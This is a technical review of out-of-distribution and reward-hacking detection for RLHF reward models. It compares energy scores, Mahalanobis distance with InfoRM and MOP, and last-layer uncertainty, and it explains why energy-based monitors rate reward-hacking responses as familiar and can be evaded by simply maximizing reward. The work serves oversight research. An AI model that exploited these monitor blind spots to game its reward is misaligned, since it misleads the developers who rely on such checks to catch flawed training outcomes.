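Ordinary language identification software would separate French summaries from English ones almost perfectly, with little computation. Translation stands in here for shifts that are harder to define, such as a new style or subject, which LeVine and colleagues left to future work. A detector that reaches 73% on French may do better or worse on an unusual style of English.

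### What the flags would be worth in use

The usefulness of a flag depends on how common shifted inputs are, but AUROC and FPR@95 do not. Suppose a developer scores 10,000 pairs, 1,000 of which have shifted responses as hard to detect as the translated ones. The threshold lets 95% of familiar pairs pass.

The detector flags 5% of the 9,000 familiar pairs, which is 450. It also flags 28.54% of the 1,000 shifted pairs, which is about 285. Of the 735 flags, about 39% are right, and 715 shifted pairs go through unnoticed. The share of correct flags changes a great deal with the number of shifted pairs:

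| Shifted pairs in 10,000 | Shifted pairs flagged | Familiar pairs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 495 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 285 | 450 | 39% |
| 5,000 | 1,427 | 250 | 85% |

Early in a training run, the policy still writes much like the SFT model, so shifted pairs are probably rare and most flags would be false alarms. Later, a larger share of flags would be correct, but thousands of shifted pairs would also go unflagged.

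The energy score can detect shifted pairs and still be of little use for finding the reward model's errors. In the middle row, accuracy is 72.3% on familiar pairs and 65.69% on shifted ones. If the energy score is unrelated to correctness within each group, the reward model is wrong on about 30% of the flagged pairs, compared with 28% of all 10,000. A developer who sent the flagged pairs to a stronger judge would then find hardly more errors than by sending the same number of pairs picked at random. The experiment didn't measure whether energy is related to correctness within either group.

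### How much of the damage comes from the translation

Part of the accuracy loss may come from translation errors rather than from the unfamiliar language. OPUS-MT may have garbled some summaries, which would lower their quality or erase differences between the two being compared.

Translation quality can have a large effect on accuracy. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested judges that read both images and text, varying only the translation system. The accuracy of one judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, fell from 68.8% with the best translator to 58.1% with the weakest, a bigger loss than any in the experiment by LeVine and colleagues. *M-RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark in 23 languages, also found that reward models do better when the translation is better.

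Accuracy also falls when the translation is good. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested four reward models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on professional human translations of both prompts and responses. Averaged over the models and over the chat and safety categories, accuracy was about 94% in English and 89% in French, German and Spanish. This drop of almost 5 points is smaller than the 7.9 points that LeVine and colleagues measured when they translated both prompts and responses. The models and data differ too much for a direct comparison, but it seems likely that the language itself caused most of the 7.9-point drop and the translator caused some of it.

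### Larger reward models

As of October 2026, no preprint appears to have repeated the energy test on a larger reward model, so the evidence comes from one small encoder and one summarization dataset. Later work on uncertainty has mostly used other methods. *RewardUQ* (2026), for example, compares models that attach an upper and a lower bound to each reward.

The findings about accuracy have held up better. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran a similar study at the same time with a reward model built on LLaMA-30B, about 70 times the size of the OpenAssistant model. From 69 distribution shifts, they selected 15 on which ordinary fine-tuning generalized poorly. The 15 include a shift from English to Spanish responses but not the matching shift for prompts. This agrees with the finding that changes to responses matter more than changes to prompts, but Clymer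 and colleagues also chose the 15 for variety and may have left out the Spanish prompts for that reason.

Small changes to the text also hurt larger models, so near-OOD errors are evidently not limited to small encoders. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on inputs changed in ways that should not affect the ranking. The changes included five rounds of translation into Spanish and back, again with OPUS-MT, and the deletion of a single word. Accuracy fell for models of every type and size, often to below chance under the more adversarial changes.

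Because *S* is close to minus the higher reward, the AUROC of 72.84% means that the OpenAssistant model mostly gave translated summaries lower rewards than English ones. The nearest evidence on detection with other models comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested larger models that tended to do the reverse. English had the lowest average reward of all 23 languages, at −0.54 standard deviations, compared with −0.30 for French, −0.27 for Spanish and −0.13 for German. In one case, a model gave an English response a reward of −4.51 and its Ukrainian translation +3.57.

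Zhou and colleagues did not compute an energy score, and their averages cover only the rejected response in each pair, whereas *S* depends mostly on the response with the higher reward. On chat prompts, two of their four models gave English higher rewards than French, German or Spanish, and the other two gave it lower ones. The models are multilingual, so a French prompt may not be very unfamiliar to them. But if the higher reward in each pair follows the same pattern, the energy score would rank French pairs as more familiar than English ones on some of these models, and its AUROC for detecting the translations would be below 50%.

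## Why the size of a reward does not measure familiarity

The energy score of a preference pair is within 0.69 of the negative of its higher reward. It can therefore detect unfamiliar inputs only if the reward model gives them lower rewards than familiar ones. This is doubtful because the training loss does not determine the overall level of the rewards for each prompt, and reinforcement learning produces unfamiliar responses by searching for high rewards.

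### The level that training leaves open

Take any reward model *r* and any function *s* that depends only on the prompt, and define a second reward model as *r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + s(x)*. For two responses to the same prompt:

$$r'(x,y_w) - r'(x,y_l) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

$$S' = -\log\left(e^{r_0+s(x)} + e^{r_1+s(x)}\right) = S - s(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the reward difference in the first line, so the two models have the same loss, accuracy and calibration. But their energy scores differ by *s(x)*, which can be any function of *x*.

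Suppose the training data contain cooking questions and no questions about tax law. Two reward models give these rewards to the same responses:

| Prompt | Rewards from model A | *S* for A | Rewards from model B | *S* for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking (familiar) | 3 and 1 | −3.13 | −1 and −3 | 0.87 |
| Tax law (unfamiliar) | −1 and −3 | 0.87 | 3 and 1 | −3.13 |

For each prompt, both models assign the same response an 88% probability of being preferred. With a threshold of 0, model A flags the tax question and model B flags the cooking question. If all prompts followed this pattern, the energy score would have an AUROC of 100% on A and 0% on B, yet both models would fit any amount of preference data equally well. In a dataset with one pair per prompt, *s* could even be chosen so that the energy score equals the number of letters in the prompt, without changing any ranking.

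Xu and colleagues argue that, for reward models in general, it is unclear what an uncertainty estimate for a single reward should measure, because even infinite data would not determine which of the equivalent models training would produce.

The usual uses of a reward model don't reveal the level either. Best-of-N compares responses to one prompt, so the offset cancels. Xu and colleagues show that it also cancels in reinforcement learning methods that compare each response with others to the same prompt, because these methods use only reward differences. A reward model with a strange level on tax questions can therefore still train a policy well. A monitor that compares single responses with a fixed cutoff is an exception, and it has the same problem as the energy score.

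Softmax classifiers have the same invariance, because adding a number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Energy scores still detect unfamiliar images fairly well, so they might also work on a reward model. But any success would have to come from something other than the loss, such as the network's structure or starting weights.

The undetermined level matters more with two outputs than with many. If *m* is the mean of the two rewards and *d* is the gap between them, the energy score splits into two parts:

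$$S = -m - \log\left(e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2}\right)$$

The second part depends only on the gap, as does the maximum softmax probability (MSP), so energy adds only *m* to MSP, and the loss does not constrain *m*. In a classifier with a thousand classes, energy minus the mean logit still depends on all thousand probabilities, whereas MSP depends only on the largest. LeVine and colleagues found that energy worked better than MSP on scrambled text, so the mean did contain useful information in their reward model.

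### What fixes the level in practice

A real network cannot easily add an arbitrary number to the rewards for each prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a single network has to score all prompt-response pairs. The weights that score cooking answers also score tax answers, which limits how freely the overall reward level can vary between the two topics.

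The final layer shows how far this helps. It computes the reward as a weighted sum of the hidden features *h(x, y)*, with a vector of weights *w*. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the preferred response and η is the step size, one training step on a pair changes the weights by:

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1-p)\,\big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big)$$

A feature that encodes only the topic of the prompt has the same value for both responses, so it cancels out of the difference between their rewards. Training on that difference leaves the feature's weight at its starting value, which is usually random. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, moves this weight toward zero and makes the reward level depend less on the topic. But training also changes the earlier layers, and therefore the features, so this doesn't determine the reward level for the whole network.

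Reward centering is another partial remedy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests subtracting a running mean from the rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifted each reward model so that the initial policy had an average reward of zero, which made different models comparable. Both methods subtract one number from all rewards, whatever the prompt. Models A and B in the table already have an average reward of zero, and they still flag opposite prompts.

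LeVine and colleagues measured detection AUROCs of 63% to 77%, well above chance, which is the best evidence that the level isn't arbitrary in practice. The invariance affects some comparisons more than others. When they translated only the responses, each French pair had an English counterpart with the same prompt and therefore the same *s(x)*, so the offsets blur the difference between the two groups without favoring either. A translated prompt has its own offset, which could raise or lower its rewards. This is consistent with the lower AUROC for prompts, though prompts may simply have less influence on the reward.

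If the preference data never pair a French response with an English one, adding a constant to the rewards of all French responses leaves the loss unchanged, just as adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt does. This may be why some of the reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested gave higher rewards to French responses and others to English ones.

### Reward hacking lowers the energy score

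Even if rewards were comparable across prompts, the energy score would rank responses in the wrong order for detecting reward hacking. Half the responses in a preference dataset are rejected ones, and training lowers their rewards relative to the preferred ones. If labelers have rejected thousands of dull answers with the same mistake, another such answer is familiar, but its low reward gives it a high energy. A response that exploits a flaw in the reward model gets a high reward and therefore a low energy, so the detector classifies it as familiar.

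For a single response, the energy score *S* equals −*r*, so best-of-N always keeps the candidate with the lowest energy. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a "Hacker" model to find exploits by maximizing the reward while avoiding detection by a separate auditor. If the auditor used an energy score, the Hacker could avoid detection just by maximizing the reward.

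To estimate the size of the effect, suppose the SFT model's rewards follow a normal distribution and the detector flags the 5% of responses with the lowest rewards. Training then raises all rewards by the same amount. The last column is for a detector that instead flags the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

| Rise in average reward | Policy responses flagged | AUROC | Flagged with thresholds on both sides |
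|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.4% | 24% | 17% |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.01% | 8% | 52% |

The ordinary detector flags fewer of the policy's responses the further the policy moves. This doesn't contradict the above-chance results on translated and scrambled text, because nobody had searched in that text for responses that the reward model overrates.

*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* contains a real example of a reward model giving the wrong response a high reward, though the error didn't come from reward hacking. The prompt asks for a speech on why one gender is superior, with scientific evidence. A small reward model scored a refusal at 7.10 and the speech at 10.59, although the refusal is labeled as the better response. The model's rewards on its training data had a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 2.31, so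 the speech scored 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. The two responses together have an energy score of −10.62, which would make the pair look extremely familiar.

### Evidence from reward overoptimization

The standard evidence that reward and quality can move in opposite directions comes from Gao and colleagues. Because human labels are expensive, they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human labelers. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices, then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward followed these curves:

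$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The values of α and β depend on the optimization method and the proxy. In best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The proxy reward keeps rising, eventually about in proportion to *d*. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to *N* = 1,000, then tested it up to *N* = 60,000. They didn't compute energy scores, but because the proxy reward keeps rising past the peak, the energy of the responses keeps falling as they get worse.

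A high reward isn't by itself evidence of hacking, because the gold reward also rises before it peaks. In the simplest model that Gao and colleagues consider, the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy reward still improves the response, but by less than the proxy reward rises. If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, the gold reward rises by half as much as the proxy reward on average. This model can't explain the later decline in quality.

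More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the highest gold reward the policy reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. In their theoretical model, the KL divergence up to which optimization helps grows with the logarithm itself. Ten times as many comparisons then add about 2.3 to it, the same as sampling ten times as many candidates in best-of-N. The preferences came from a model rather than people, and the experiment covered best-of-N and an idealized form of reinforcement learning without training a policy. Still, it suggests that the problem isn't limited to the smaller models and datasets of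 2022.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of the energy score on hacked responses. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets of reward hacking into a benchmark, but the six detectors it tests are language models that read the text. The best reached an AUROC of 96%. Many of the examples involve cheating on automated tests or tampering with a grading program, so a learned reward model wouldn't necessarily give them high rewards. Some of the datasets include a hacked and a clean response to the same prompt, so comparing their energy scores directly would be fairly easy. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) examines hacked responses using a distance in hidden features rather than the energy score.

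### Thresholds on both sides and reference responses

Flagging unusually high rewards as well as low ones would not show whether a policy had really improved, because a real improvement that raised rewards by the same amount would produce just as many flags. In the calculation above, this method flags 17% of the policy's responses after a rise of one standard deviation and 52% after two, with the same 5% of false alarms on the SFT model.

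Thresholds on both sides still depend on the arbitrary level for each prompt. A developer can remove it by sampling several responses from the SFT model to the same prompt and comparing the new response's reward with theirs:

$$z(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y) - \mathrm{mean}_j\, r(x,y_j)}{\mathrm{sd}_j\, r(x,y_j)}$$

Here *y_j* are the reference responses. The offset *s(x)* cancels in the numerator and doesn't affect the standard deviation, so models A and B would give the same *z*. The developer can compute the reference values once for each training prompt and store them. The references should come from the SFT model, since responses sampled from the current policy would shift along with the response being tested.

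However, subtracting the offset also removes any information the reward level gave about the prompt. If the reward model gives low rewards to everything written about tax law, *z* will not show it. The correction is therefore useful only for detecting shifted responses.

Different training data or a different kind of model would avoid the ambiguity. Xu and colleagues note that ratings of individual responses on an absolute scale would determine the reward's level, but such ratings are scarcer than preferences. They instead chose a pairwise preference model, which has no level to determine.

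### A learned energy over rewards

In *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, Lochab and Zhang add a network to a finished reward model that has about 3% as many parameters as the reward model itself. The added network learns which reward values are plausible for a response and uses them to correct the reward.

The small network takes two inputs, a possible reward *r* and the response's embedding *e*, a list of 512 numbers from the reward model's last hidden layer. Its output *f(e, r)* is higher when the two fit together, and the energy is −*f*. This defines a probability distribution over rewards:

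$$p(r \mid e) = \frac{e^{f(e,r)}}{Z(e)}$$

*Z(e)* scales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Training this network requires a reward for each response, but preference data contain only choices. Lochab and Zhang therefore use the reward model's own rewards, after discarding the roughly 25% of pairs in which it scores the rejected response higher. They add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.1 to each reward, because the original may be slightly wrong. The network then learns to distinguish the noisy reward from 768 others drawn from a wider distribution around the original, with a standard deviation of 3.5.

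To correct a new reward, the method starts from the reward model's value and takes up to 50 steps toward a higher *f*. If that value is outside the range from −2 to 2, the method starts from a random point inside the range instead. Lochab and Zhang chose this range because most rewards on the training data fall within it. A normal distribution with a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 2.31 would have only about 60% of its values there, so random starts may be quite common.

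The range limits only where the search starts, so the corrected reward can fall outside it. In the example about gender, both original rewards were outside the range. The correction lowered the refusal's reward from 7.10 to 6.46 and the speech's from 10.59 to 0.49, which correctly ranked the refusal above the speech. The example doesn't show whether 0.49 was the most plausible reward for the speech or just where the search stopped after a random start.

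The main test was RMB, a benchmark that averages accuracy on pairs and in best-of-N selection, for both helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Size of the reward model | RMB average before | RMB average after |
|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 42.66% | 45.98% |
| 1.3 billion | 38.77% | 41.12% |
| 2.6 billion | 40.13% | 42.63% |
| 8 billion | 66.69% | 66.86% |

The smallest model improved most on harmlessness pairs, from 52.14% to 58.11%. Its average on RewardBench rose from 55.10% to 56.16%, but its accuracy on chat fell from 81.01% to 78.21%. The three smaller models were poor to begin with, and the smallest ranked helpfulness pairs slightly worse than chance. The 8-billion-parameter model started out much better and gained almost nothing, so the method's value for strong reward models is doubtful.

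Lochab and Zhang also trained a policy for 3,000 steps with the smallest reward model and measured quality with a larger one. The correction raised peak quality and delayed the decline, but reward hacking eventually occurred with every method they tried.

The method can lower a suspiciously high reward, which would count as a sign of familiarity under the energy score *S*. But it only returns a corrected reward and doesn't mark the input as OOD. Using the highest value of *f* as an OOD score would have the same problem as using the size of the reward. The training loss only compares possible rewards for the same embedding, so adding any function *c(e)* to *f* doesn't change the loss. The distance between the original and corrected rewards isn't affected by *c(e)*, so it might be a better OOD score.

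### Energy loss in the policy

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, measure a third quantity, this time inside the policy. The "energy" of a hidden state is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The energy loss of a layer is the energy of its input minus the energy of its output, averaged over all the tokens (words or word pieces) in the response:

$$\Delta E = \|h^{\mathrm{in}}\|_1 - \|h^{\mathrm{out}}\|_1$$

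Miao and colleagues found that energy loss in the policy's final layer rose steadily during reinforcement learning, and rose most for responses that GPT-4 had identified as hacked. They found this pattern in four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on dialogue and summarization. Despite its name, energy loss is unrelated to the reward model's outputs or its training loss.

Miao and colleagues then used energy loss to change the reward. They subtracted a multiple of the absolute difference between the policy's energy loss and the SFT model's on the same prompt, so a departure from the SFT model's value in either direction lowers the reward. In one comparison on helpfulness prompts with Llama3-8B, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy on 76% of prompts and a policy trained without the penalty on 7%. Against a policy trained with the usual KL penalty, the figures were 59% and 11%.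 GPT-4 both identified the hacked responses and judged these comparisons, though Miao and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people as judges. Computing energy loss requires access to the policy's hidden states, which a developer has during training but an outside monitor may not.

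## Distance from known responses in the model's hidden features

Before a reward model outputs a reward, its last hidden layer represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers called hidden features. A developer can store the features of familiar responses and measure how far a new response's features are from them. This distance can be large even when the new response has the same reward as a familiar one. Unlike the energy score, this method requires access to the model's hidden activations.

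### Distance in units of spread

Ordinary (Euclidean) distance treats all features alike. But if familiar responses vary widely in one feature and hardly at all in another, an odd value of the second says more. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. Let μ be the mean of the familiar features and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For a response with features *h*:

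$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h-\mu)}$$

Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean 0 and variances of 1 and 4. The points (3.5, 0) and (0, 3.5) are equally far from the center in ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances are 3.5 and 1.75, because the second feature has a standard deviation of 2.

If the familiar features follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. A developer can then convert the distance into a p-value, the chance that a familiar response would lie at least as far out. With two features, the p-value is *e* to the power −*D*²/2, which gives 0.002 for the first point and 0.22 for the second. With a threshold of 0.01, the developer would flag only the first point.

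The distance also works better than the energy score when rewards are very high. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a response whose reward is four standard deviations above the average for familiar responses must have a Mahalanobis distance of at least 4. The energy score would classify the same response as very familiar.

### From one Gaussian per class to a single one

The detector comes from image classification. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class, using one covariance matrix for all classes. An image's OOD score is its squared distance to the nearest class mean.

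Lee and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that if the classes have this form, the probability of each class given the features is exactly a softmax. But a good softmax classifier need not have Gaussian features, because multiplying all the class densities by the same function of the features leaves the class probabilities unchanged. As partial support for the assumption, they found that assigning each picture to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax.

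These are the results for a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the unfamiliar pictures:

| Score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| ODIN | 96.7% | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers combined | 98.4% | 8.6% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers and altered input | 99.1% | 3.6% |

The basic score beats MSP but not ODIN. Most of the improvement comes from additions to the score. One addition slightly changes the input image, as ODIN does. Another combines layers, which is easier to apply to text, but Lee and colleagues chose each layer's weight by training a small classifier on validation samples.

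A reward model has no classes, and "preferred" and "rejected" can't serve as classes because the preferred answer to one prompt may be worse than the rejected answer to another. The same problem had already come up in text generation, where *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) fits a single Gaussian to the embeddings of the training inputs or outputs. It also extends a relative version of the score, which compares the distance to this Gaussian with the distance to a broader "background" Gaussian.

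A single Gaussian can fit the hidden features badly. *Rainproof* (2022) plots the hidden features of translation models and finds several clusters, none of which is represented well by the mean of the fitted Gaussian. Suppose, in one dimension, that half the familiar responses lie around −5 and half around 5, and that each group has a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the variance is 26. The distance is then 0.98 for a typical response at 5, but 0 for a response at 0, which resembles nothing in the data. A reward model could have this problem if, for example, refusals and full answers form separate clusters.

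### A reward model with a bottleneck

The most detailed test of this distance on reward models appears to be in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, by Miao, Ding and colleagues. They train a new kind of reward model, InfoRM, whose features have to pass through a narrow bottleneck, and apply the distance to it rather than to an ordinary reward model.

For each response, the language model inside InfoRM outputs a mean *m* and a standard deviation *s* for each of 128 or 256 numbers. InfoRM draws the numbers from these Gaussians, and a small network turns the resulting code *t* into a reward. The aim is for the code to keep what predicts human preferences and drop the rest. In terms of mutual information *I*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, training maximizes:

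$$I(t;\, \text{preference}) - \beta\, I(\text{input};\, t \mid \text{preference})$$

Neither quantity can be computed directly, so Miao and colleagues maximize a lower bound. With *g(t)* as the reward, the bound for one preference pair is:

$$\log\sigma\big(g(t_w)-g(t_l)\big) - \beta \sum_{y \in \{w,\,l\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(t \mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The first part is the Bradley-Terry term. The second charges each response for a code that differs from standard Gaussian noise. (β here sets the strength of the compression, not the policy's KL penalty.) For each number in the code, the charge before multiplying by β is:

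$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \log s^2\right)$$

A number with *m* = 0 and *s* = 1 has no penalty and carries no information. With *m* = 2 and *s* = 0.5, the penalty is 2.3, or 0.23 after multiplying by a β of 0.1. That is about the loss on a pair that the model ranks correctly with 80% confidence, so a number has to improve preference predictions enough to offset its penalty.

The penalty applies to each response separately, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. If a number in the code reflects only the topic of the prompt, it does little to separate the two responses but still adds to the penalty, so training should tend to remove it. This may help in finding hacked responses, but it probably also makes the distance worse at finding unfamiliar prompts. The experiments don't test the effect on unfamiliar prompts.

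The bottleneck makes the reward model slightly more accurate on new data. Across four language models and four benchmarks outside the training distribution, InfoRM scored 0.4 to 6.2 points higher than a standard reward model. On data like the training set, the difference was half a point or less in seven of eight comparisons.

### Counting outliers during training

To detect reward hacking, Miao and colleagues compute the codes of many responses from the SFT model and take their mean and covariance. They then measure the Mahalanobis distance of each policy response's code from this distribution and convert it to a p-value with a chi-squared test. The Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP, is the share of policy responses with a p-value below 0.01. If the SFT codes were exactly Gaussian, a policy whose responses were still distributed like the SFT model's would have a MOP of about 1%.

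The experiments used four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 labeled a policy's response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. In every setting, hacked responses had much larger distances than the policy's other responses, most of which stayed close to the SFT responses.

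This is better evidence than a test on translated text, because it compares hacked and normal responses from the same policy. A detector that only separated new responses from old ones would have flagged both kinds. However, Miao and colleagues show the separation in plots, so it is hard to compare with the AUROCs for the energy score. The labels also cover only obvious faults, so a fluent answer that confidently stated a factual error would count as normal, whatever reward it received.

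MOP was low early in training and rose sharply when outliers appeared, so developers can use it as an alarm. In one test, Miao and colleagues trained a policy on the rewards of a standard reward model and used MOP to decide when to stop. The resulting policy was better than one trained with a KL penalty when evaluated with GPT-4. InfoRM served only as a monitor in this test, so a developer could add it to a training run without replacing the reward model.

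### How far to trust the p-values

Before testing, Miao and colleagues apply an extra mapping to the codes, which they say makes hacked responses stand out more. They also discard samples outside a high-probability ellipsoid so that the rest are closer to Gaussian. Both steps are reasonable engineering, but they imply that the SFT codes are not Gaussian enough to use as they are.

Discarding outliers also makes the fitted cloud too small. In the two-feature example, if the data are Gaussian and the developer keeps only the innermost 95%, the estimated variances shrink by 16%, and a test meant to flag 1% of familiar responses flags 2.1%.

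Estimating the covariance from too few responses has a larger effect. With 128 features, the chi-squared test flags squared distances above 168. If the mean and covariance come from 10,000 reference responses with Gaussian features, the test flags about 1.4% of new responses from the same distribution. With 1,000, it flags about 14%. A developer who saw a MOP of 14% would suspect reward hacking even though the policy hadn't changed.

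The simplest fix is to ignore the chi-squared distribution and set the threshold so that 99% of held-out SFT responses pass, much as with the energy score. This corrects the false alarm rate but can't improve a poor ranking of the responses.

Having many features also makes a change in one direction harder to detect. The typical squared distance of a familiar response is 128, so a response that is ordinary in 127 directions has to be about 6.4 standard deviations out in the last one to reach the cutoff of 168. With only two features, the cutoff would be lower, and 2.9 standard deviations would be enough to reach it. A hack that mainly exploits one direction, such as length, could therefore raise the reward a great deal before the test flagged it.

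### The distance as a penalty

Miao and colleagues also subtract the distance from the reward during reinforcement learning, which they call IBL regularization:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \gamma\, D(t)\big]$$

The usual KL penalty depends on the probability of every token. IBL lets the wording vary as long as the response's code stays near the codes of the SFT responses. The table compares policies trained with InfoRM and IBL against four alternatives. Each cell gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the IBL policy, then the percentage on which it preferred the alternative. The rest are ties.

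| Alternative | Llama2-7B, helpful | Llama2-7B, harmless | Mistral-7B, helpful | Mistral-7B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 59.8 / 10.9 | 65.8 / 6.4 | 80.9 / 7.8 | 80.5 / 7.6 |
| Standard reward model with KL | 66.3 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 16.1 | 76.1 / 8.8 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| InfoRM with KL | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| InfoRM alone | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 |

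The last row isolates the effect of the distance penalty. On helpfulness prompts the effect is modest, a margin of 4 points for Llama2-7B and 12 for Mistral-7B, so most of the improvement over a standard reward model must come from the bottleneck. On harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still led to some hacking, the penalty adds about 22 points. But an ordinary KL penalty does nearly as well there, losing by 6 points with either model. When Miao and colleagues trained with twice as many helpful prompts as harmless ones, which makes hacking rarer, the margin over InfoRM alone fell to 2 points on helpfulness and 9 on harmlessness.

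The paper also cites the low MOP of policies trained with IBL as evidence that the penalty works. This is partly circular, because the penalty and MOP use the same distance. A policy trained to keep that distance small will have a low MOP even if it has found bad responses close to the SFT ones. Using MOP to choose γ has the same problem, since a stronger penalty should lower MOP whether or not the responses improve. GPT-4's comparisons, which also favored γ = 0.1, are more independent evidence, although GPT-4 also labeled the hacked responses.

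A real improvement can also raise MOP. Suppose the SFT model gives only final answers to arithmetic questions, and reinforcement learning teaches the policy to show its working. If labelers prefer to see the working, the code should reflect this difference, so IBL would discourage the change. The normal responses in these experiments stayed close to the SFT distribution, so the experiments don't show how the method would treat a large improvement.

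Miao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the penalty. If the reward is linear in the features, and the true weights lie within a certain ellipsoid around the learned ones, then the lowest reward consistent with the data is the learned reward minus a multiple of a Mahalanobis-type distance. Maximizing this worst case is called pessimistic reinforcement learning. The derivation assumes that the features have zero mean and that the preference data come from the SFT model. InfoRM computes its reward from the latent code with a small network, so the reward isn't linear in the code, and the argument motivates the penalty without guaranteeing that the penalized reward is the worst case.

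### Results that depend on the feature space

The separation between hacked and normal responses doesn't carry over to standard reward models. Miao and colleagues plotted the same kinds of responses in a standard model's features and found them more scattered, with outliers that did not reliably correspond to hacking. They conclude that MOP and IBL work only in InfoRM's features. A developer with an existing standard reward model would therefore have to train a second model with a bottleneck to use the distance.

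Even with InfoRM, other distances do not separate hacked responses from normal ones. The two groups overlap heavily in Euclidean distance, and cosine distance, which compares only directions, is close to zero for all responses.

The bottleneck pushes the codes toward a standard Gaussian, which has the same spread in every direction. If the SFT codes matched it, the Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances from their mean would be identical. Since only the Mahalanobis distance works, the codes must vary much less in some directions than in others, and hacked responses seem to stand out in directions where SFT responses hardly vary. The Mahalanobis formula divides by the variances, so the small ones have a large influence on the result, and the reference set needs to be large and representative to estimate them well. The cosine result is also hard to reconcile with the assumption of zero mean, because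 codes that all point in nearly the same direction can't have an average close to zero.

A more basic limitation is that InfoRM computes both the reward and the distance from the same code. Suppose labelers rarely checked facts, so that training removed factual accuracy from the code. A true answer and a false one in the same style would then get the same code, and therefore the same reward and distance. No distance computed from the codes could detect the reward model's error in rating them equally.

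### Uncertainty in the last layer

In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) measure a similar distance in an ordinary reward model, but they derive it by considering how wrong the reward could be. They assume that the language model's features are good enough for general use and that the weak point is the final layer, whose weights depend entirely on the preference data.

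Let *e* be the features that the last layer receives, so that the reward is *e* multiplied by the weights φ. The preference data determine some combinations of weights precisely and others only loosely. Zhang and colleagues describe this with an ellipsoid around the learned weights that should contain the true ones. It is narrow in directions where the data contain many large features. The uncertainty of a reward is the largest error that any weights inside the ellipsoid could cause:

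$$U(x,y) = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_{i}\big(e_{i,w}\,e_{i,w}^\top + e_{i,l}\,e_{i,l}^\top\big)$$

The sum runs over the preferred and rejected responses of all preference pairs, λ is a small constant that makes the matrix invertible, and *b* sets the size of the ellipsoid. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and adds to the error bound a constant that cancels when comparing responses. In practice Zhang and colleagues tune *b*, so *U* is a relative score rather than an actual bound on the error.

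If the features have a mean of zero and λ is negligible, *U* equals the Mahalanobis distance from the preference data, multiplied by *b* and divided by the square root of the number of responses. In that case, *U* ranks responses in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance, but it also shrinks as more data are added.

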